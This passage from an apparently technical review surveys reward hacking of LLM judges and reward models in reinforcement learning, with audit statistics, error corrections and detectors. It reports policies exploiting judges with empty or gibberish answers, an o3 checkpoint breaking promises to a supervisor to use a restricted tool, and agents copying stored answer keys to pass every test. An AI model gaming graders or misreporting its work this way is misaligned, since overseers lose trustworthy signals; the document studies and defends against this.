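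Training against the better judge gave worse results. After about 450 steps, the training score jumped while the score from GPT-4o, the gold grader, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish. Its best checkpoint before training collapsed averaged 55.6%, barely above the result for the rules alone. GPT-4o had agreed closely with people on 1,000 ordinary answers, and these exploits are so plainly wrong that its falling score is easy to believe.

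A training run with xVerify-3B, a discriminative judge, showed no hacking. The gap between the judge's score and GPT-4o's stayed below 0.004 throughout, and accuracy on a hard competition test was still rising at the end. Huang and colleagues also tested judges on 13 kinds of misleading answer, and the table gives the success rates for three of them.

| Judge | Misleading opening | Explanation instead of an answer | Empty symbols |
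|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, before fine-tuning | 21.7% | 25.5% | 23.6% |
| Generative, after fine-tuning | 35.0% | 27.6% | 29.5% |
| Discriminative (xVerify-3B) | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

They suggest that text in the response can influence a judge's reasoning before it reaches a verdict, whereas a judge that gives its verdict directly has less reasoning to influence. However, xVerify-3B is also twice the size of the other judge and was trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The untuned judge also failed many of these tests but was never hacked in training, perhaps because the policy was too weak to find faults that a stronger one might have found.

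Huang and Liu studied different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Comparing "0.5" with "1/2" takes little reasoning, so a long written argument mostly adds opportunities for error. Judging an essay without a reference takes much more reasoning, and on that task the judges that scored immediately were the first to fail. Neither study supports preferring one kind of judge in general.

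Reward models are also vulnerable on problems with known answers. Gupta and Joshi describe runs that used process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, to reward whole solutions. In one run with a small policy, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%. In another study, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the policy's responses, which suggests much of the gain came from wording.

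Reward models and judges can also differ in whether they more often accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that one reward model for maths accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In a separate study, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The test sets were different, so these figures don't establish a general difference between reward models and judges.

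### Whether policies learn to aim at the grader

Reinforcement spreads whatever scores well, so a policy can learn to write an invented rule and then praise itself without having any notion of a grader, even though it appears to be addressing one. If the behavior is only a habit, it would persist when the grader changes, whereas a policy that aims at the grader would adapt to the new one.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test for reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can reward hack without reward-seeking. For example, it might always skip difficult software tests out of habit. A reward-seeking model might also behave well as long as its grader rewards good behaviour.

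The test changes a model's beliefs and measures how its behaviour responds:

1. The researchers write documents, such as news articles and academic papers, in which the grader prefers one feature and another party prefers the opposite. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents.
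3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning either preference, and count how often each uses the feature.

The grader gap is the first copy's rate minus the second's. If the documents only made list comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them more and the gap would stay near zero. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and respond to that instead.

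Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow during the run. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the developer, the gap changed comparatively little. This control makes it less likely that the grader gap grew simply because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better.

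In another evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
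|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the large gap comes mostly from the copy that learned that honesty was rewarded. That copy kept its promises even though its documents said the leadership wanted the task completed. Its good behaviour might not last if its beliefs about the grader changed.

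To test the method on known preferences, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In a set of short Python tasks, each copy had the largest gap in favour of the party it had learned to please. The result for the grader copy shows that the method can detect a preference for pleasing the grader. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning creates that preference, because the researchers trained it in with direct examples.

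Models trained to reward-hack are a more natural test. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained this way had an average grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less for a similar version of Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the work, notes that this difference matches Redwood's own view of how strongly each model had taken up hacking.

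The o3 checkpoints offer the best evidence that reward-seeking can grow without anyone training for it, but they come from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on published checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, and found no such effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that such training need not produce reward-seeking. Neither study compared reward models with judges, so it remains unclear whether one kind of grader encourages reward-seeking more.

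### Which traits spread during training

Reward-seeking may spread because it works in many settings. Suppose training consists of 10,000 updates, divided equally among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced up to 1,000 times if there are ten environments, but only up to ten times if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards could earn reward in every environment, so it could be reinforced up to 10,000 times in either case.

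*Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of this idea. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more variety is needed, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework, called trait selection decomposition, also predicts that more varied training with the same compute favours strategies that work across environments. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. Such a framework can explain why a trait spread in a given run, whereas Højmark's method measures whether the trait is present.

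The prediction resembles the finding of Li and colleagues that a wrong answer spreads more when a checker accepts it on many problems. It also suggests that using a single reward model or judge for every prompt is risky, because a policy could exploit the same weakness throughout training. Varying the graders might reduce the reward from exploiting any one of them, but it could favour a policy that detects which grader is scoring it.

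### Reward models and judges side by side

The table combines results from different tasks and models, so differences between the columns do not always come from the type of grader. It marks where the studies discussed so far offer no direct evidence.

| | Reward models | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of error** | Flawed or limited preference data, and responses unlike those in the data | Plausible wrong answers, empty responses, false claims inside the response, and gaps in rubrics |
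| **Quality during training** | Gold score rises, then falls | Same rise and fall for judges without reasoning. With strong reasoning judges, the gold score can keep rising while responses become useless. |
| **Transfer of exploits to other graders** | Some exploits worked on every member of an ensemble, but a general language model detected more of the hacking. | Exploits transferred to other model families in maths and to GPT-4.1 in open-ended tasks. |
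| **Effect of KL limits** | Similar to early stopping in Gao's experiments | Did not prevent hacking of judges without reasoning. *No direct evidence for distilled reasoning judges.* |
| **Effect of ensembles** | Reduce over-optimisation, but shared errors remain | A unanimous panel of three model families failed in maths. *No direct evidence on training with panels in open-ended tasks.* |
| **Ease of inspection** | A single number without reasons | People can read the reasons, but these may endorse an exploit. *No direct evidence that reading them reveals hacking sooner.* |

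## Measuring and correcting judge errors with a small set of labels

No kind of grader in these comparisons was reliably safe to train against. However, most teams can afford trusted labels for a few hundred responses, from experts or a much more expensive model. That is enough to check whether a judge's scores still track quality, but correcting the judge's errors usually takes many more labels.

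### Why old error rates mislead

A judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the responses. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge mentioned earlier, caught 68% of wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. It was one of 15 models that judged one another's work in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make visible mistakes, while stronger models more often made one early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, which is harder to spot.

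These figures come from two different models, so they don't measure drift within a training run. The maths runs checked against hidden answers do measure it. In those runs, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91, although the policy got no better at maths. So error rates can go out of date either because the policy improves or because it learns to exploit the judge.

Judge errors also depend on how difficult the questions are. Gupta and Joshi, citing a study by Zhou and colleagues, report that judges rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest. If training moves on to harder problems, the judge will probably reject a larger share of correct answers.

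A small tuning set can be just as misleading. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, adjusted a judge's instructions until its code-quality ratings matched the reference ratings for 80% of a subset of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54, the same instructions gave 51.9% agreement. The judge therefore matched the reference on 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning but only 16 of the other 39. Even if the instructions had not been tuned on those 15, the 95% interval for the agreement rate would run from about 55% to 93%. Engineers rated the 15 directories, while a model calibrated to their ratings scored the other 39, so some of the disagreement may come from that model's errors.

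### An audit, step by step

An audit of a judge that accepts or rejects responses can run as follows:

1. Collect responses from the current policy. The responses from the latest training steps will do, as in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, who calculated error rates from the 256 responses that each step already produced.
2. Separate the responses that the judge accepted from those it rejected, and draw a random sample from each group.
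3. Have someone label both samples without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. Scale each sample up to the size of its group, and calculate the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and $J$.
5. Put an interval around each estimate.
6. Repeat with new responses at a later checkpoint, and compare.

Suppose the policy has written 10,000 responses, of which the judge accepted 8,000. The auditor labels 200 from each group.

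| | Responses | Labelled | Wrong in sample | Estimated wrong | Estimated correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,000 | 200 | 30 | 1,200 | 6,800 |
| Rejected | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 1,200 | 800 |

Of the accepted responses, 30 out of 200, or 15%, are wrong. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for a proportion $p$ in a sample of $n$, is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

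with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 11% to 21%.

This 15% is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, whereas the false-positive rate is the share of *wrong* responses that the judge accepts. An estimated 2,400 responses are wrong and the judge accepted 1,200 of them, so the false-positive rate is 50%, with an interval of about 41% to 59%. The true-positive rate is 6,800/7,600, or 89%, and $J$ is about 0.39. A team that labelled only accepted responses could easily think this judge is fairly strict, because those labels can't measure the false-positive rate.

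About 90% of the uncertainty in the false-positive rate comes from the accepted sample, because each label there represents 40 responses instead of 10. Most additional labels should therefore go to accepted responses.

The labels used to audit a judge also need checking. Zhu and Kang re-examined 600 human-written database queries from a widely used training set and found errors in 372 of them. One author proposed each correction, a second checked it independently, and a third settled disagreements. Models trained on the original labels were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. An audit that used labels with this many errors would measure the labellers' mistakes as much as the judge's.

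### How many labels an audit needs

Comparing checkpoints takes more labels than describing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each checkpoint needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

labels. If the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 15%, this gives about 680 labels per checkpoint. A rise from 10% to 20% takes only about 200. A small audit can therefore miss the beginning of reward hacking but should notice once the exploit has spread.

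Finding a rare exploit is a different problem, because one clear example may be enough. If 1% of responses contain the exploit, the chance of missing it in $n$ random responses is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. An exploit in 0.1% of responses, as in the earlier three-answer example, would take about 3,000 responses.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the error rate when an audit finds no errors. Zhu and Kang checked 100 of their judge's decisions, found no errors, and concluded with 95% confidence that the error rate was at most 3%. This suggests the judge is accurate on average, but training could still reinforce an exploit that starts out far rarer than 3%.

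### Combining judge scores with labels

A judge can score every response, while people can label only a few. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for using both. Let $f$ be the judge's score and $y$ the true label, 1 or 0. With $N$ judged responses and a random sample of $n$ labelled ones, the estimated accuracy is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

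The first term is the judge's pass rate, and the second corrects it by the average error in the labelled sample. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 responses. In a labelled sample of 200, it passes 162, but only 154 of the 200 are correct. The correction is −8/200, or −4 percentage points, so the estimated share of correct responses is 76%.

The estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled sample is drawn at random from the outputs of the policy being evaluated. Reusing a correction from an earlier checkpoint breaks this guarantee. In the maths runs, the judge's pass rate was 51 points above the true accuracy before training. Subtracting the same 51 points after training would give an accuracy of 40%, twice the true figure.

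How much the judge's scores add depends on how well they track the truth. With a poor judge, the formula above can be less precise than the labels alone, so a refined version multiplies every $f$ by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. For a judge that accepts or rejects, and with very many judged responses, $n$ labels are then worth

$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2} \qquad \text{where} \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{J^2 A(1-A)}{q(1-q)}$$

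Here $A$ is the policy's accuracy and $q$ the judge's pass rate. The table shows what 200 labels are worth with three judges.

| Judge | $J$ | Policy's accuracy | 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of correct and 5% of wrong answers | 0.90 | 76% | About 820 |
| The judge in the audit example | 0.39 | 76% | About 240 |
| The maths judge after training against it | 0.06 | 20% | About 200 |

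Prediction-powered inference therefore saves the most labels while the judge is still accurate and almost none once the policy has hacked it. For a yes-or-no judge, sampling accepted and rejected responses in proportion to their numbers saves just as many labels, so the method is more useful when the judge gives graded scores.

### When audit labels become a training signal

Hidden labels can influence training even if no update uses them. Suppose a team saves 20 checkpoints, measures each on the same 200 labelled questions and keeps the best. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 50% and their errors are unrelated, the selected checkpoint will score about 57% on those questions on average, but only 50% on fresh ones. This is best-of-$n$ selection with the labelled set as the grader. Using the same labels to adjust prompts, learning rates and stopping times increases the selection pressure.

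The reusable holdout slows this down. The team keeps a working set of labels, which it can examine freely, and a holdout that only a program can read. When the team asks for a checkpoint's accuracy, the program calculates it on both sets. If the two figures agree within a slightly randomised margin, the program returns the working-set figure, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they disagree, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and counts the query towards a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the team needs a new holdout. With only a few hundred holdout labels, the noise would hide small differences, so the method suits larger sets.

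With few labels, using each batch once is simpler. When Zhu and Kang found mistakes in their judge's decisions, they revised its prompt and drew a new random sample to check the revision. They had not used their final sample of 100 to make any earlier changes, so its clean result is meaningful.

Wahi used an automated system to rewrite an agent's instructions. The system could see the pass rate on a frozen holdout set, but not the failed cases. On the largest set of tests, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and 10.5 points on the 19 held out. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence, but the holdout gain amounts to only two cases.

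### Answer keys that agents can read

Labels can also leak directly. In Wahi's early contract-analysis tests, the agents could read stored results from previous runs, which included the expected answers. They copied the answers and passed all 47 cases. Without file access or stored results, they passed 68.1%. The same thing happened in six sets of tests, where every run with access to the answers scored 100% and runs without it scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

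Wahi discovered the leak through a faulty test case. Its answer key treated a punctuation mark as a serious contract violation, which no honest analysis would do, yet the agents passed the case. Wahi now includes cases that an honest agent cannot pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

These agents were not being trained by reinforcement learning, but if a policy in training found the answer key, every copied answer would receive full reward and the optimiser would reinforce the copying. Audit labels, and any old logs or cached results that contain them, should therefore be kept out of any environment the policy can reach.

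### Adjusting the update for known error rates

If an audit has estimated the judge's acceptance rates, $T$ for correct answers and $F$ for wrong ones, the training program can adjust the scores. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace a verdict $r$ of 1 or 0 with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - F}{T - F} = \frac{r - F}{J}$$

To correct a judge's score of 1 for accept or 0 for reject, subtract the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, then divide by the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. The average corrected score is then 0 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones. For example, one reward model, with its scores converted to accept or reject, accepted 67.6% of correct answers and 21.6% of wrong ones, so an acceptance becomes 1.70 and a rejection becomes −0.47.

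Since the same two rates apply to every prompt, the correction multiplies all differences between scores by $1/J$. Ordinary GRPO cancels this factor when it divides by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either leave out that division or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of error-free scores. When they leave it out, the correction has the same effect as a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty.

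They trained two small models on GSM8K against two reward models, without dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows the final accuracy.

| Policy | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |

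On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

Removing noise may not explain the whole gain from the correction. In a test with artificial errors, the Llama model reached 71.0% when trained with the correction, compared with 65.7% when trained on error-free scores. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. The change in effective learning rate is another possible reason.

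They also ran GRPO with corrected scores but kept the usual division by the standard deviation. By their own argument, this version should give the same updates as no correction, yet with one reward model, accuracy was 72.8% instead of 76.5%. They take this as evidence that the second adjustment is necessary, but it looks more like ordinary variation between runs. This 3.7-point difference is larger than four of the six gains they report for maths with real reward models.

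Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a similar correction and a second one that needs only the false-negative rate, $M$. To see how one rate can be enough, give accepted answers a weight of $M$ and rejected ones a weight of $M - 1$. The average weight of a correct answer is

$$(1-M)M + M(M-1) = 0$$

and that of a wrong answer is

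$$FM + (1-F)(M-1) = F + M - 1 = -J$$

Correct answers score $J$ higher on average, so the average update points in the right direction. This version never divides by $J$, so it is more stable when the judge is poor. The first correction does divide by $J$, so at $J = 0.1$ it would put accepted and rejected answers ten points apart, and every wrong verdict would have a correspondingly large effect.

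Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that the model rechecks about 10% of rejections and that, with real checkers, the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward. The estimate can be updated as the policy changes, but its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the model doing the rechecking.

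### Where these corrections fail

Both methods assume that the judge's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Zhu and Kang tested the second of Cai's corrections, along with four other modified algorithms, on training data in which half the reference answers were the model's own mistakes. None did meaningfully better than ordinary GRPO, and all scored more than 3% lower on MATH-500 than training on clean data did. Gupta and Joshi found that the correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

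One pair of rates cannot describe such errors, because $J$ is negative on the problems with wrong reference answers but positive on average. A correction based on the average $J$ therefore still rewards wrong responses on those problems.

The correction fails in the same way when the judge always accepts an exploit, because the exploit then gets the same corrected score as an accepted correct answer. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against exploitable false positives.

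The rates also go out of date. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated theirs once, before training, on a fifth of the dataset. They made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones or adding bugs to programs, but a trained policy may make quite different mistakes. Correcting the maths judge's scores with its rates from before training would have given wrong answers an average of 0.81 after training instead of 0, close to the 1 for correct answers. Updating the rates would reveal the problem but not solve it, because by then $J$ was only 0.06 and the corrected scores would be extremely noisy.

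### Repairing the judge itself

Labelled errors can also be used to improve the judge. Wahi first rewrote the code-quality judge's instructions in four rounds, adding stricter definitions, score limits and checking steps, but agreement never rose above the original 46.3%. Making the judge give its reasons before its score, without changing the rubric, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. This is a gain of five directories out of 54, so it may not be reliable.

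Retraining can do more against a specific exploit. In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu, for example, fine-tuning stopped policies from collapsing onto empty responses. Gupta and Joshi report that, over ten training runs, the average number of wrong acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42. The median fell from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the drop in the average.

When the researchers searched for strings that misled the retrained judges, they found new ones that got wrong answers accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policies in these runs had half a billion parameters, and a more capable policy might have found such strings during training. Zhao and colleagues used a similar remedy, training a judge on cut-off responses labelled as incorrect. According to Gupta and Joshi, that judge's acceptance rate for content-free responses fell to 0.1%, but nobody tested it in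 a training run.

A repaired judge needs a new audit with new labels, since it has already learned from the old ones. The audit should include correct answers, because a judge can reduce its false positives by rejecting more answers, including correct ones.

### Alternating with a trusted grader

A training program can periodically replace the judge instead of correcting it. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues used the true answers at regular intervals and the faulty checker for the remaining steps.

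When the planted error had only stalled progress, using the true answers once every ten steps was mostly enough to restore learning, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. When the error had caused a collapse, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required true answers on every second step.

In most cases the policy kept using the exploit, and the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 1. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything and had no further effect on training, while the steps with true answers continued to improve accuracy. Most of the faulty checker's steps therefore wasted compute, and the policy still produced the trigger, which could do harm if the trusted grader were later removed.

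The method also uses a lot of labels. A 500-step run with 256 responses per step needs 12,800 verdicts if it uses true answers on every tenth step, and 64,000 if it uses them on every second step. This is practical when the trusted grader is an answer key or a stronger model, but not when it is a panel of experts.

### Choosing which problems to label

For problems with a single answer, one label can grade every response to the problem, so it makes sense to label the problems where the automatic score harms training most. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this using a majority vote instead of a judge, treating the policy's most common answer to a problem as correct. Training on this score alone improved accuracy at first, but then the majority was wrong more and more often and performance collapsed. When they kept the wrong majority answers out of training,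 performance stayed stable.

They measure the value of a label by how far it would change GRPO's advantages:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{G} (A_i - \tilde{A}_i)^2}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$ with the true answer, and $\tilde{A}_i$ is its advantage with the majority answer. If the majority is right, the gap is zero. If five of eight responses give the same wrong answer, two are correct and one gives another wrong answer, the gap is about 5.3. If none of the eight is correct, the true advantages are all zero and the gap is 2.8. A label is therefore most useful when the policy sometimes finds the right answer but gives a particular wrong answer more often.

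Calculating the gap requires the true label, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict the gap from features such as response length, the spread of answers and the policy's internal activations. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right. The training program keeps the majority answer where it seems reliable, obtains true answers for the problems with the largest predicted gaps, and drops the remaining problems.

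With a budget of 20% of the problems, they trained three sizes of Qwen3. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| True answers used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, largest true gaps | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, chosen by the classifiers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
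| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labels for random problems gained almost nothing, while the classifiers recovered between 55% and 88% of the benefit of labelling everything.

Much of the classifier method's benefit seems to come from discarding unreliable scores, which requires no labels. Better selection cannot fully explain the benefit, because the classifiers also beat selection by the true gaps, which they only predict. The classifier method dropped the doubtful problems, while the other methods kept training on majority answers for all the unlabelled problems, including wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues trained on the purchased labels alone, every other selection method improved, including random choice.

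One could calculate the same gap from a judge's scores, but the experiment does not show that the approach would work with a judge. A majority vote fails mostly on problems the policy finds hard, whereas an exploit can get undeserved high scores from a judge on every problem, including those where a classifier trained on earlier labels would predict that the judge is right.

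## Signs of judge exploitation that need no labels

A team that can't run a labelled audit at every checkpoint may want a warning of reward hacking that doesn't require one. Moya and colleagues proved that the record of prompts, answers, scores and gradients can't provide this warning by itself. A label-free signal must therefore use other information, such as a second judge, a rewritten response or the policy's internal activations. Most of these signals still need some labels at the start, usually to set an alarm threshold.

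### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues compare how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its prompt. They give the policy the rubric for each of 300 test prompts and have it write ten responses. They then calculate the average log probability per token that the policy assigns to each response, first without the rubric and then with it. The self-internalisation gap is the average difference:

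$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[\ell(o_{ij} \mid x_i) - \ell(o_{ij} \mid x_i, C_i)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $C_i$ its rubric, $o_{ij}$ a response and $\ell$ the average log probability per token, with $N = 300$ and $K = 10$. If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.7 with it, the gap is −0.2. A gap near zero means the policy already writes as it would if it were given the rubric.

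The gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 within each of the four main runs. Any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly, so comparing their peaks as stopping points is a better test. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. With the strong judge, the gap and the panel's score also peaked near the end, so the informative runs are the two with the weak judge and similar ones with larger policies.

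A team can recognise a peak only after passing it. Mahmoud and colleagues also don't set a rule for when the signal should trigger an alarm, so it has no hit or false-alarm rate.

The gap also doesn't show whether the rubric is bad. It kept improving to the end of the medical run with the strong judge, although the panel mostly preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric. A policy could make the gap meaningless by writing the same thing with and without the rubric. Always giving an empty response, for example, would produce a gap of zero, the best possible value. Mahmoud and colleagues checked that the responses written with the rubric did not get worse in their runs, and other teams would need to do the same.

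### Disagreement between judges

Another warning sign is a response that the training judge accepts and other judges reject. This sign is useful only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The reference answer was the majority verdict of 100 people.

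To measure how much independent information the judges provide, Kohli calculated the average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ between the errors of each pair of judges. For $k$ judges, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 provide the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. Five judges already provide 1.96, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. Two other datasets of this kind gave 2.35 and 2.48 votes, and a task that compared pairs of responses gave 2.0.

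The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, even when they had access to the correct answers. People also disagreed about many of these questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. However, Kohli found that question difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

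All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 29 of them. Flagging every question on which they disagreed would therefore have caught 251 of the panel's 280 errors, or 90%. It would also have flagged 430 of the 720 questions that the panel got right, a false-alarm rate of 60%.

These judges graded fixed material. When a policy trains against a judge, it can learn to exploit errors that other judges also make, as happened in Zhou's maths runs. Tracking the difference between two judges' pass rates might still help detect exploitation. Zhou's error rates imply that the training judge's pass rate was 18 percentage points above Llama's before training and 33 points above afterwards. A team could have noticed this increase without labels, but the difference would stay the same if a policy fooled both judges equally.

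### Changing the form and keeping the content

If a response loses much of its score when someone rewrites it without changing its meaning, the judge was probably rewarding presentation. Su's reformatting test applied this idea to one set of trained models. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) turned it into a detector that can run at every checkpoint.

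The detector makes five versions of a response with a different format, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs, and five that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its main points. Let $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ be the average drops in score for the two kinds of change. The test statistic is

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon}$$

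where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The detector flags a response if $G$ is above about 0.6, a threshold that the researchers chose using human labels. In one legitimate summary, the drops were 0.08 and 0.15, so $G$ is about 0.35.

Akter and colleagues say that $G$ always lies between 0 and 1, but this fails when a content change raises the score. In their example of an exploit, the format change lowered the score by 0.31 and the content change raised it by 0.12, which gives a $G$ of about 1.6. The detector still flags that response, but if the format change had lowered the score by only 0.10, $G$ would have been negative and the response would have passed.

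They tested the detector on 1,200 human-labelled examples from policies trained against GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B. They report a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged responses that were exploits), a recall of 78.6% (the share of exploits flagged) and a false-positive rate of 6.2%. The precision and recall can't be averages across tasks and judges, because they are identical to the figures for summaries judged by GPT-4, and every other combination of task and judge scored lower. Elsewhere the paper gives a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2% for the full detector on all 1,200 examples.

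The full detector also tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with human scores, which requires labels. Without that component, precision was 69.2%, meaning about three in ten alarms were false, and recall was 72.1%.

The test depends on rewriting that preserves meaning. When an automatic check found that a reformatted version had changed the content, the false-positive rate rose to 18.3%. The test also misses exploits that survive reformatting. On its own, it caught 76.4% of exploits that depended on format but only 18.3% of invented citations, 14.2% of confident false claims and 11.7% of responses that flattered the user by agreeing. Reformatting doesn't correct a wrong sum, so the test would probably have missed much of the hacking in Zhou's maths runs.

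### An agent that reads the training log

A phrase that looks harmless in one response becomes suspicious if it appears in almost every high-scoring response after a certain training step. Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL environment, therefore gave a language-model agent the whole training log. The agent receives the step number, prompt, rubric, response and training score, but not the clean score or any information about the planted bias.

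The agent compares early and late responses, looks for a pattern that might explain the rising scores, and writes short programs to count how often it occurs. It then examines the steps around the increase more closely. If no explanation passes these checks, it can finish without raising an alarm. The table shows its estimates of when hacking began, averaged where there were repeated attempts.

| Planted bias | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
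|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

The agent detected hacking in all six runs. Four of its estimates of when hacking began fell within the reference range, and the other two were five and six steps early. A simpler monitor that used the same model to read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps missed hacking in three runs. The agent used about 1.7 million tokens per run, which cost roughly five cents. Claude Code, a general coding agent, cost $1.56 per run with Claude Opus and gave less accurate estimates.

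Wang and colleagues don't report testing the agent on clean runs, such as the two in which the policy never adopted the planted bias, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. This is a serious gap because responses also change in many ways during healthy training, and an agent told to look for hacking might mistake one of those changes for an exploit.

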